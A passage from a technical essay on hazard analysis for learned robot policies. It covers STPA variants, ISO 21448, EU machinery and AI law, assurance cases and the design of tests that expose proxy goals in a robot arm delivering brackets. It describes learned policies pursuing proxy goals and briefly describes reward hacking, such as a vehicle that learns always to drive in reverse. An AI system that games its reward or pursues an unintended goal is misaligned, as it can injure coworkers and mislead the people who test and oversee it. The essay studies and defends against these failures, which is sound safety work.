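One entry in the list of process-model flaws is more useful for finding the problem. It covers feedback that a controller takes to represent something it doesn't. An analyst who applied this to the camera image would ask what else in the picture the policy could be using to locate the tray, and a big clamp that is always next to the tray is a natural answer. But a frozen image or glare from a lamp would also explain why the policy lowers a bracket in the wrong place, so a hurried team could write down only those two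 causes.

### What people believe about the robot

The technician, one level above the network in the diagram, has a much clearer process-model flaw, however one classifies the network's fault. STPA treats people as controllers too, and their beliefs about the system are their process models. The technician believes that the policy follows the tray, so moving the tray seems harmless. An analyst can learn of this belief by asking the technician, but has no such way to find out what the network is following.

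Much of the published work on STPA for collaborative robots concerns what people and robots each assume the other is doing. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) examines a robot with a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base. The base has three modes: it drives itself between tasks, stands still while an operator guides the arm by hand to pick something up, and follows the operator sideways during drilling.

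The study analyzed only the module that steers the base. Its process model has six variables, including whether an operator is close, whether the base is in the expected mode and whether its position signal is correct. These variables allow 96 combinations, which the study reduced to four or five cases for each command, given or withheld. The analysis still found specific dangers, including one during drilling, when the operator stands with their back to the base. If the base wrongly accepted commands to steer in any direction, it could creep toward them unnoticed.

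A working safety stop can hide another fault. If the base is in the wrong mode while a safety stop holds it still, the operator sees a stationary robot, as in hand-guiding mode, and the wrong mode becomes apparent only after the stop ends. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest locking the arm during a safety stop, so that it feels different from hand-guiding, and putting any warning light at the handles, where the operator is.

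The same thing could happen in the bracket cell. If a sensor stops the arm whenever it gets near a hand, the coworker sees the arm stop but can't tell that it was heading for the wrong place. The stop prevents the injury, which matters most, but it also removes the evidence of a wrong goal. A log of where the arm was going each time it stopped would preserve some of that evidence.

Lesage's *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York, applies STPA to a generic collaborative robot that takes a component from an operator. It identifies unsafe actions such as grabbing the component before the operator has let go, or releasing it during a handover before it is secure. Possible causes of an early release include a slippery component and a robot configuration that doesn't check the grip. The analysis also treats staff training as a command, which a new starter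 might not receive because nobody noticed that they needed it.

This is fairly close to the case of the new coworker in the bracket cell, but it concerns what the coworker knows about the robot. The analysis does not consider whether the robot would move differently because a different person is standing there.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-armed robot that supports patients who can't hold the posture needed for a breast X-ray. It uses STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient, and SHARD for the robot's side. SHARD is a relative of HAZOP that applies guide words such as "early", "late" and "value" to each step of a process.

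Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, with no broken component involved. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient has settled, or approve a motion plan without checking its safety margins. Trusting the automation too much was one of seven errors that could happen at any stage. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore changed the system's requirements so that safety depends less on people's timing. The robot may now move only after certain checks are complete, and these must be repeated after an interruption or an unexpected movement.

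A similar rule would suit the bracket cell. After someone moves the tray, the arm would stay locked until the technician had watched one delivery with nobody else at the bench. This would work whatever the policy had learned, as long as something, such as a switch under the tray, detects that the tray has moved.

Published experience with STPA in factories is limited. Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) carried out the two case studies in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* because real-world examples and practical guidance were hard to find. They also found that analyzing a new system differs from analyzing an existing one. This difference probably matters for learned policies, because a factory that buys a trained policy can no longer change the demonstrations it was trained on. More recently, *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios* (Berger, Buysse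 and colleagues) tested the method on three scenarios in an autonomous factory.

### Adding the training process to the diagram

The development team released the network after it passed an acceptance test, and the technician reasonably but mistakenly assumed that it did what they said. Most STPA analyses of learned systems leave the developers out of the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that combined STPA with machine learning, and 29 modeled only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because the root cause of a bad output may lie in the data or the training, and watching the finished system won't reveal it.

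DeepSTPA extends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) by adding control loops for each stage of development: preparing the data or simulated environment, training, evaluation and deployment. It also divides the network into layers and treats each layer as a function that could fail. Its test case was an emergency braking system for cars, trained by reinforcement learning. The developers' unsafe control actions included choosing the wrong training settings and "incomplete reward function design", such as neglecting a secondary goal that the system should also meet. Inside the network, an image-processing layer might discard too much detail for real traffic.

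Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA, their own method, as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more difficult. Adding loops to a diagram almost guarantees a longer list of unsafe actions, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra actions would have led to accidents.

A policy can learn a proxy goal even when its reward is correct. This happened in CoinRun, where a developer checking the reward would have found nothing missing. The bracket policy had no reward to check. Incomplete rewards are also a hazard, as when a team rewards deliveries but forgets to penalize touching a hand.

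The extended diagram can include the mistake in the bracket cell if the team looks at the data as well as the reward. One of the development team's commands is to supply demonstrations, so the unsafe control action is "The development team supplies demonstrations in which the tray is always beside the fixture, when the tray may be elsewhere in use."

The next step is to ask why the team would do this. The training loss and the acceptance test give the same results whether the policy follows the tray or the fixture, so the developers have no sign of a problem. Leveson and Thomas note that a controller's process model can be faulty because the design lacks feedback the controller needs. The corresponding safety requirement is that, before release, the development team must see where the arm goes when the tray and the fixture are apart.

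Placing the fault in the developers' belief is more useful than placing it inside the network, because it identifies who has to do what. It also avoids the puzzle about process models and control algorithms, since that belief is clearly a process model and clearly wrong.

DeepSTPA's remedies are less specific. For one fault inside the braking network, it lists poor generalization as a possible cause and recommends data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data. This would help the bracket policy only if the alterations separated the tray from the fixture. Changing the lighting or adding blur would leave them side by side in every copy.

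### Replacing the diagram with experiments

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to opaque networks. Ordinary STPA assumes that analysts can isolate individual control actions and trace how the controller chose them, which is very difficult for a policy trained end to end as one network. RL-STPA keeps the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions but replaces the control structure with a list of mission phases. Analysts then look for loss scenarios by experiment.

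Testers degrade the policy's sensors with noise, delays or an obstruction that blocks up to half the field of view. They also make the motors lag or respond erratically, and add wind, fog or moving obstacles to the environment. If the policy does badly, the developers either restrict the conditions in which people may use it or retrain it and repeat the process.

The demonstration used a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its mission had three phases: takeoff and flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The drone trained on the whole mission for 20 million time steps. The researchers then tested obstacle avoidance separately, with 20 runs at each wind speed.

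| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Still air | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training. In still air, its success rate fell to 90% when a cluster of three trees replaced a single tree. They added training stages with increasing wind but have not yet reported whether these helped.

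In still air, the drone got past the single tree in every run, but it violated the required minimum distance of 25 cm. The analysis had listed this as a hazard at the outset. The success rate alone would not have revealed it, so it was worth recording the flight paths as well.

Wind is a good test of a drone's skill, but it doesn't show which goal the drone is pursuing, because it blows the drone off course whether that goal is the right one or a proxy. The layout of the obstacle test makes a proxy even harder to detect. The drone starts at a fixed distance from the tree, and the target is the same distance from the tree on the other side, so "fly to the target" and "fly to the point opposite the start" require the same path at every wind speed. Testers would have to move the target to distinguish the two goals, and target position is not one of the listed disturbances.

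Noise would be equally uninformative in the bracket cell. With a blurred image or lagging motors, the arm might drop a bracket or put it down crookedly, and the testers would rightly record a loss of skill. But as long as the arm still worked, it would aim beside the fixture, where the tray is during the test. A team could run thousands of trials and produce a careful table of safe operating conditions without learning whether the policy follows the tray or the location beside the fixture.

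Testers can easily fix this by adding "tray position" to RL-STPA's list of disturbances. The method's systematic search would then be an advantage, because it would try many positions instead of the one or two that somebody thought of. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show which conditions go with failures but not why the network fails, and that the tests can miss rare cases. A moved tray is not particularly rare, but the current list omits it.

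A program that supervises the robot at work can also use the limits this analysis produces. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes a safety supervisor that Amazon Robotics is developing, with an architecture derived from STPA. Negri uses STPA because older standards, including ISO 12100, assume that designers have fully specified a machine's behavior in advance. Such a supervisor could, for example, ground a drone in strong wind, but it would have no rule about trays unless the analysis had already shown that their position mattered.

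### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, often ones that involved software and no component failure. They say it also took less time and money. They describe some cases in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. This last result is the most relevant to proxy goals, because an analysis is useful only if it works for people who don't already know the answer.

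But Leveson developed STPA, and other comparisons are less one-sided. A study led by Sulaman compared an FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA of the same system and concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* found that STPA performed better, but it compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, not FMEA. Zacharaki and colleagues consider FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks how critical each failure is, poorly suited to human-robot collaboration because it can't deal with unpredictable interactions. They base this on earlier work, not on a comparison of their own.

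None of these comparisons tested whether analysts could find a proxy goal. For the bracket cell, the methods would probably differ little at first, since a competent team using either one would record that the arm might deliver to the wrong place. They would differ more afterward, when the FMEA team rates that failure as very unlikely and turns to the slipping gripper, while the STPA team still has to explain how a wrong delivery could happen. The STPA team's diagram would also include the technician and the developers, whom an FMEA of the robot would normally leave out.

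### How much depends on the analyst

The quality of that explanation depends heavily on who does the analysis. Lesage found that STPA has no criterion for deciding when the list of unsafe control actions or causes is complete, and that the analysis reflects the safety engineer's own view of the system. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, and these claims can both be right. The types cover every way a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts and causes. An analyst will think of "the gripper is not above the tray" more readily than "the fixture and the tray are no longer side by side".

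No second team repeated the analysis in either the York example or the mobile robot study, so neither measures how much the results would vary between teams. Hong and colleagues say STPA depends heavily on highly experienced experts.

They propose using language models to reduce this dependence. In their example, GPT-4o helped analyze an app that recommends hiking trails. It identified 145 possible losses for 20 groups of people and organizations, then 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards cost under two dollars. With human supervision, the researchers merged them into 50. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten, so a team that works this way will have many candidate hazards to sort through.

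That could still be a worthwhile trade-off for a learned policy. A long, model-generated list would probably include an ordinary possibility like a moved tray, and current models are much more capable than GPT-4o. The earlier experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo identified the cheese and its corner as indistinguishable also suggests this. But an expert might delete the entry while sorting the list, as can happen when pruning a HAZOP list.

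### Asking what else predicted the answer

STPA can represent this hazard well, including the wrong delivery, the technician who moved the tray, and the developers who had no feedback to warn them. A team using it may still miss the hazard, because no step requires them to ask what training left ambiguous.

When analysts build the control structure, they already list the information each controller needs for its responsibilities and the feedback that supplies it. For a learned policy, it would help to add a column for anything else that predicted that information in the demonstrations.

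| Information the task requires | Feedback that supplies it | What else predicted it in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tray is | Camera image of the tray | The fixture's position; distance from the left edge of the bench |
| Whether a hand is in the way | Camera image of the hand | No prediction needed, since the answer was always no |
| Whether the gripper is holding the bracket securely | Gripper reading | Time since the gripper closed |

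The first row leads directly to the fixture. The second may be even more important, because a policy could match the demonstrated actions perfectly without responding to hands. A team worried only about the tray might well have overlooked this.

People would still have to fill in the last column, and they would miss some entries, such as a shadow or a camera angle that nobody thinks of as information. A program could catch some of these by searching the recorded demonstrations for quantities that always changed together or never changed. People could also derive a test from each entry, such as moving the tray away from the fixture, putting a dummy hand in the arm's path, or loosening the bracket shortly after the gripper closes.

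## How standards and law treat hazards that arise without a fault

Carmakers faced hazards without a fault before most robot builders did. A driver-assistance camera can miss a pedestrian in low sun even though the lens is clean and the software runs as written. The older functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so ISO (2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards like this. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which BSI distinguishes from safety when a system fails.

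### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 traces such accidents to a shortcoming that was in the system all along and a situation that brings it out.

The shortcoming is a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, where the description of what the system should do is wrong or has gaps, or a performance insufficiency, where the system's technical capability is too limited. According to *ISO 21434 之 标准解读*, a Chinese guide that reproduces several of ISO's definitions, a specification only has to be "possibly incomplete" and contribute to hazardous behavior to count as insufficient.

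A triggering condition is whatever in the situation activates the insufficiency. For the missed pedestrian, the triggering condition is the low sun and the insufficiency is the camera's poor performance in glare.

Engineers then sort scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas, according to the software company itemis. Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for example by driving many miles in varied conditions.

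### The bracket cell in these terms

The bracket policy's insufficiency is that it follows the fixture, as it already did during the acceptance test. The triggering condition is a tray that no longer stands beside the fixture. The arm would go to the old spot whether or not the coworker's hand was there, so the hand is not a triggering condition. Its presence only turns the hazardous behavior into an injury. If the policy moved differently when it saw a different person, the new coworker would also be a triggering condition.

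| Scenario | Actual area | Where a team that trusts the camera would put it |
|---|---|---|
| Tray beside the fixture, hands back | Known, safe | Known, safe |
| Tray moved, nobody at the bench | Unknown, safe | Known, safe |
| Tray moved, hand in the tray's old place | Unknown, unsafe | Known, safe |

The team may well have thought of the last scenario, which is unknown only because nobody knows what the arm will do in it. It would help to count a scenario as known only once somebody has watched this version of the policy in it.

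### Whether a proxy goal fits

The definition doesn't require a trigger to be unusual or adverse, so a hazard triggered by something as ordinary as a moved tray can still be recorded. But the usual examples from driving, such as glare, fog and worn lane markings, make the task harder, whereas a moved tray is as easy to see as before. A team that looks for triggers by listing difficult conditions will therefore miss it, which is the same mistake testers make when they add wind and sensor noise.

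A more serious doubt is whether this is a "performance insufficiency" or an "insufficiency of specification". The first term seems wrong because the arm delivers every bracket precisely to the place it is aiming for, and the second because "put the bracket in the tray" was a good instruction.

Either label seems legitimate. The team could treat the demonstrations as part of the specification, in which case the demonstrations were incomplete. Or it could define the required capability as finding the tray in any layout, which the policy cannot do. The two labels suggest different remedies, and a sharper written specification changes nothing in the network until someone also collects new demonstrations.

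Extra sensors may not help either. itemis points out that a second camera of the same type only duplicates the weakness of the first, and recommends complementary sensors. But even a complementary sensor wouldn't help a policy like Controller B in the STPA example, which locates the tray correctly but ignores it.

ISO 21448 uses a model that separates sensing, planning and acting, which is of little help with a policy that does all three in one network.

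A proxy goal fits the broad category of functional insufficiency better than either of its two subcategories. The broad category is still useful because it lets the analyst record the hazard without inventing a broken part. itemis says a classical, fault-oriented FMEA misses such hazards completely, though an FMEA that lists functions can include them.

### From roads to workbenches

ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles, but neither of its central definitions depends on roads. A robotics team can therefore borrow the vocabulary unchanged, though doing so doesn't give a robot cell any formal status. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology and that most of the studies concentrated on physical safety.

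ISO 21448 covers functions for which awareness of the situation is critical to safety, according to BSI. When the method is applied to a bench, an integrator who relies on force and speed limits could argue that the policy's awareness of the bench isn't critical to safety, and so never start the analysis. Such limits don't rule out burns, dropped loads or misplaced speed zones, and whether the argument is sound depends on those hazards.

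The other difference favors robots, because a factory can control where its trays go in a way that a carmaker can't control where pedestrians walk. Bolting the tray to the bench removes the unsafe scenario. It also gives up much of the flexibility that makes a learned policy attractive, so it suits a cell that rarely changes.

### Sorting AI by its role in safety

The closest guidance for machines in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and as a tool for developing safety functions. The bracket cell is an example of the second use, as long as nobody relies on the policy to protect people.

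The report divides these uses further into lettered usage levels. Level A is AI within a safety-related system, and level B is AI used to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, for instance by making the safety function intervene more often. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function well enough to rule out any such effect.

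Level D is reasonable for the bracket policy if one slow speed limit covers the whole bench, since the safety controller takes no input from the policy. If the slow zone covers only the area around the tray, level C is more accurate, because the zone protects people only if the arm goes where the integrator expects.

A second scale sorts the technology by how far engineers can assure it. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the missing assurance. For Class III, they cannot yet identify such methods. A small network that recognizes a few fixed shapes might be in Class II. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters would probably be in Class III if someone proposed it as a safety function, because so little can be established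 about what it has learned.

The technical report only informs, but its successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is a technical specification and can set requirements. ISO/IEC plans three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC says the series deals with the same three uses of AI and includes details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. The work is slow. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1 in May 2024, and Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

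ISO's earlier report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, is less strict, as long as the machine stays within boundaries that the manufacturer has specified. Whether the machine crosses a boundary then depends on how the manufacturer states it. The arm that follows the fixture never leaves a boundary defined as an area of the bench, but it breaks the rule "brackets go only in the tray" on the first delivery after the tray moves, and something other than the policy has to detect that.

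### The EU Machinery Regulation

Part of this guidance will soon have a counterpart in EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. The regulation was first printed with a starting date of January 14, which was later corrected. An amendment in July 2026 did not change the corrected date, as a note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms.

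Manufacturers must carry out a risk assessment with essentially the same steps as in ISO 12100. They must also consider hazards that are foreseeable as "an intended evolution of its fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". This addition hardly helps with the bracket cell, because the policy stopped changing before the sale and nobody intended it to deliver to the wrong place. The general duty to identify hazards does apply, and it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union judges compliance under conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which surely includes sliding a tray along a bench.

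A later clause is more promising, and few rules come as close to prohibiting goal misgeneralization. If a machine has self-evolving behavior and is designed to work with varying autonomy, its control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The natural reading is that the machine must stay within both. The tray's old place is inside the arm's movement space, but lowering a bracket there is outside the task of filling the tray. However, the drafters were probably thinking of machines that wander off or start doing something new.

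Such machines must also, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators, such as what they are going to do and why. A light projected onto the spot where the next bracket will land could have warned the coworker. The robot would have to aim the light using its planned movement, because a screen repeating the instruction would have shown "placing bracket in tray" as the arm came down on her hand.

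| Duty | Machines it covers | Does it reach the frozen bracket policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards in foreseeable use and misuse | All | Yes |
| Prevent errors in control logic from causing hazardous situations | All | Probably, if a learned proxy counts as an error |
| Assess hazards from intended evolution | Self-evolving | No |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving, with varying autonomy | Only if the policy counts as self-evolving |
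| Third-party assessment of machine learning | Self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions | No |

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. However, an outside body must be involved for safety components with self-evolving behavior that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and for machines with similar systems built in. For those machines, the outside body assesses only the built-in systems. A learned person detector that stops a robot arm could therefore need outside assessment, while the policy that moves the arm would not.

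The European Union justifies the stricter treatment by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of these systems. The bracket policy has at least the first three. Under the European Union's consolidated text, the European Commission can add categories of machinery that present a serious inherent risk, and uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods is one of the grounds for choosing the strictest procedure. Learned policies that work near people seem like plausible candidates. But the Commission must also consider accident records, and a new technology has few of them.

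Moving the tray after the sale would probably not require a new assessment under this law. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A moved tray might meet the first two conditions but not the third. If the manufacturer plans retraining from the start, the risk assessment should cover it as a foreseen software update.

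### Is a frozen policy "self-evolving"?

The regulation contains no definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and most learned systems on the market no longer learn once they are in use.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that systems frozen after training still count because their behavior came from learning, and it explicitly includes reinforcement learning policies. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it benefits from a broad reading. But its argument is reasonable, because a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning.

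The wording, however, suggests that a frozen policy is not "evolving", a term that normally describes something still changing. The European Union first describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". Its explanatory text also exempts software from third-party assessment if it is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen policy falls between these two descriptions. It can no longer learn or evolve, but it is doubtful that it counts as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", because nobody programmed where the bracket goes.

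A policy that the manufacturer retrains every month on the customer's data is harder to exclude, because the machine's behavior evolves over its life even though each version is frozen.

Industry associations complained about this uncertainty in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They asked the Commission to delay third-party assessment of AI until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the interpretation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay, and the 2026 amendment did not grant one.

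A cautious manufacturer would treat a frozen policy as self-evolving, at least for the duty to stay within the defined task. It would write the task down and check that the arm keeps to it, which is worth doing even if the law turns out not to require it.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" AI, and until July 2026 these were due to apply directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different list, so only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on harmonized standards made under the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle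 no longer need a separate assessment under each law.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticize the change on behalf of the trade union confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They object that the safeguards are unsettled until 2028 and that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

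The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all such products to the same day in August 2028, so these duties would not have applied to the forklift before then even if machinery had stayed on its original list. Ståhl and Romani make a stronger point when they say that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the requirements over.

The AI Act's high-risk rules may not affect the bracket policy. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union explains that AI intended solely for automation or performance optimization has no such function. But the definition also covers components whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, which again raises the question of whether a policy that works as trained has failed. The high-risk class has also been limited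 to products that need third-party assessment, and the policy would not create that need for the bracket arm.

This is unfortunate because one of the duties the Commission must carry over is data governance, which includes looking for gaps in the training data. Training data in which the tray never moved has such a gap. The duty would probably apply to the person detector's data but not to the demonstrations that taught the arm where to go.

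### What an assurance case asks about the objective

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), describes in more detail the evidence a developer should collect to build a safety case. It defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The work has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. If the evidence at one stage falls short, the team goes back to an earlier one.

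*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed dataset to inspect. AMLAS-RL replaces datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they are building the system. The developers must keep a log that records the reward function.

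The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in zones that could damage the goods.

| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500 trials) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
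| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests, then missed two of the three requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data management stage. The example is a good argument for targeted tests by a separate team. Its evidence about the unsafe zones is weaker, since an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20.

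None of this evidence is directly about what the policy is pursuing. AMLAS-RL comes closest when it addresses reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward while doing something undesirable. Its example is a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Checking for reward hacking tests whether the designers wrote the right reward, so it could miss a proxy goal that the policy learned from a correct reward.

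The vehicle in the example was fairly safe from the bracket cell's problem because its training plan put the goal, the obstacle and the unsafe zones in random places in every episode, so "go to the goal" and "go to the spot beside the obstacle" called for different movements. But the plan did this because the positions would vary in use, and no stage required the developers to separate possible goals.

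In a factory, the same guidance could justify the opposite choice. Under AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and they judge relevance and completeness against a description of the operating environment. If that description reads "a bench with a tray beside a fixture", demonstrations in which the tray never moves match it. The independent verifiers work from the safety and data requirements, so they could easily assume a fixed tray too. The description would need to list everything on the bench that someone might move, and the safety case would need an explicit claim that the arm follows the tray when the tray moves and the objects around it do not.

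## Testing for a proxy goal before deployment

A safety case can claim that the arm follows the tray, but somebody has to test the claim, and more tests of the usual kind add little. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the scenes on a bench are proxy-distinguishing, so that following the tray and following the fixture lead to different places. If testers draw $n$ scenes independently at random, the chance that they draw no distinguishing scene at all is

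$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Share of distinguishing scenes | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 0.1% of test scenes distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, a team needs about 3,000 tests to bring the chance of drawing no such scene below 5%. The bottom row describes an acceptance test on the original bench, where the tray never moves. Even drawing a distinguishing scene may not be enough to expose the proxy goal, because one wrong delivery in 1,000 leaves a success rate of 99.9% and looks like an ordinary slip.

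A small number of trials also can't rule out a substantial failure rate, even if the policy passes all of them. After $n$ trials without a failure, the highest failure rate $q$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so $q$ is roughly $3/n$. Twenty trials without a failure, a typical number for a physical robot experiment, are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%.

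The same reasoning applies to rates per hour. If dangerous events happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $T \approx 3/\lambda$. Supporting a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without such a failure, which is 340 years for one arm or four months for a thousand arms running the same network.

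Testers can avoid most of this by choosing distinguishing scenes on purpose. A policy that always follows the fixture fails the first such test. If a policy goes to the wrong place only 20% of the time, repeating the same scene 14 times gives a 95% chance of catching it.

### Designing separating tests

A separating test is a proxy-distinguishing situation that testers set up on purpose. A team can design a set of them in four steps:

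1. List everything that always occurred together in the demonstrations, and everything that never changed.
2. For each entry, write down what the arm would do if it relied on that cue.
3. Break one pairing at a time, leaving the rest of the scene as it was in training.
4. Score each trial as the right task, the wrong task or a loss of skill, and record unsafe contact separately.

For the bracket cell, two arrangements tell the three likeliest cues apart.

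| Arrangement | Arm follows the tray | Arm follows the fixture | Arm goes to a fixed spot on the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray moves, fixture stays | Tray | Tray's old place | Tray's old place |
| Fixture moves, tray stays | Tray | New place beside the fixture | Tray |

To save time, a team could move the tray to the right and the fixture to the left, so that each cue leads to a different place in a single trial. But the arm is more likely to fumble at an unfamiliar bench, and the team would then learn nothing about the arm's goal from that trial.

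π0.5 handled small moves but not large ones, so a test with only a small move could miss the problem. The testers should also try several distances in both directions, including the largest move the bench allows.

Testers also need to vary the coworker's habits, such as keeping their hands back. They can do this with a dummy hand that measures force and a foam block in place of the bracket. They would place the hand in the tray, where the tray used to be, and along the arm's path, then withdraw it late or only halfway. An arm that follows the tray perfectly may still lower a bracket onto a hand in the tray. The tests should also include different sleeves, gloves and standing positions, since these all appear in the camera's images.

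The accident in the example needed both a moved tray and a hand, so some tests should combine changes. A list of 12 entries gives 12 single changes, 66 pairs and 4,096 combinations in all. A team can probably test all the single changes and pairs.

Scoring the wrong task separately, as LIBERO-CF does, requires a record of where the gripper went. If the arm descends beside the fixture and drops the bracket just before the planned release, a tester who looks only at the result would write "dropped". The tester should also record that the arm had already moved to the wrong place.

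The procedure can't find a pairing that nobody listed. For example, if the team collected every demonstration in the morning, the policy might locate the tray partly by the shadow of a window frame. The arm would then pass all the tests above if the team ran them before noon. An automated search can try far more scenes than a team would think of, but it varies only what somebody has told it to vary. RL-STPA's perturbation tests, for example, did not include the target's position.

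### A simulated coworker who looks for accidents

One kind of search varies what the person does. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) placed a simulated worker in models of robot cells and used Monte Carlo tree search to find movements that could end in injury. Each sequence of movements has eight steps, and each step is one of 36 combinations of walking and bending, so there are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. The algorithm simulates a few of them, scores how dangerous each one was, and then concentrates on sequences that begin like the dangerous ones. The search succeeds when the worker can touch the robot arm while the arm is moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for that part of the body.

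People who had not helped develop the method designed six cells, each with one deliberate flaw. The guided search and a purely random search each had ten runs per cell, with up to 320 sequences per run.

| Flaw in the cell | Average sequences to find it, guided | Average sequences to find it, random | Runs that missed it, guided | Runs that missed it, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker can reach the arm through a feed opening | 16 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
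| Safety mat covers only the front of the cell | 132 | 203 | 1 | 4 |
| Reduced speed is safe for the arms but not for the head | 83 | 116 | 0 | 1 |
| Arm is within reach of the light curtain before it can stop | 15 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two scanners stops only its own robot | 69 | 174 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

The guided search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs and the random search in 7. In the guided search's one miss, the simulated worker kept reaching around the right side of the fence, where it could touch only a slow part of the arm, and never found the dangerous contact on the left. In Compliance's *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* describes an earlier trial of the idea, with three flaws in a single cell. Two versions of the guided search found them in 28 and 29 of 30 runs, and random search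 found them in 14.

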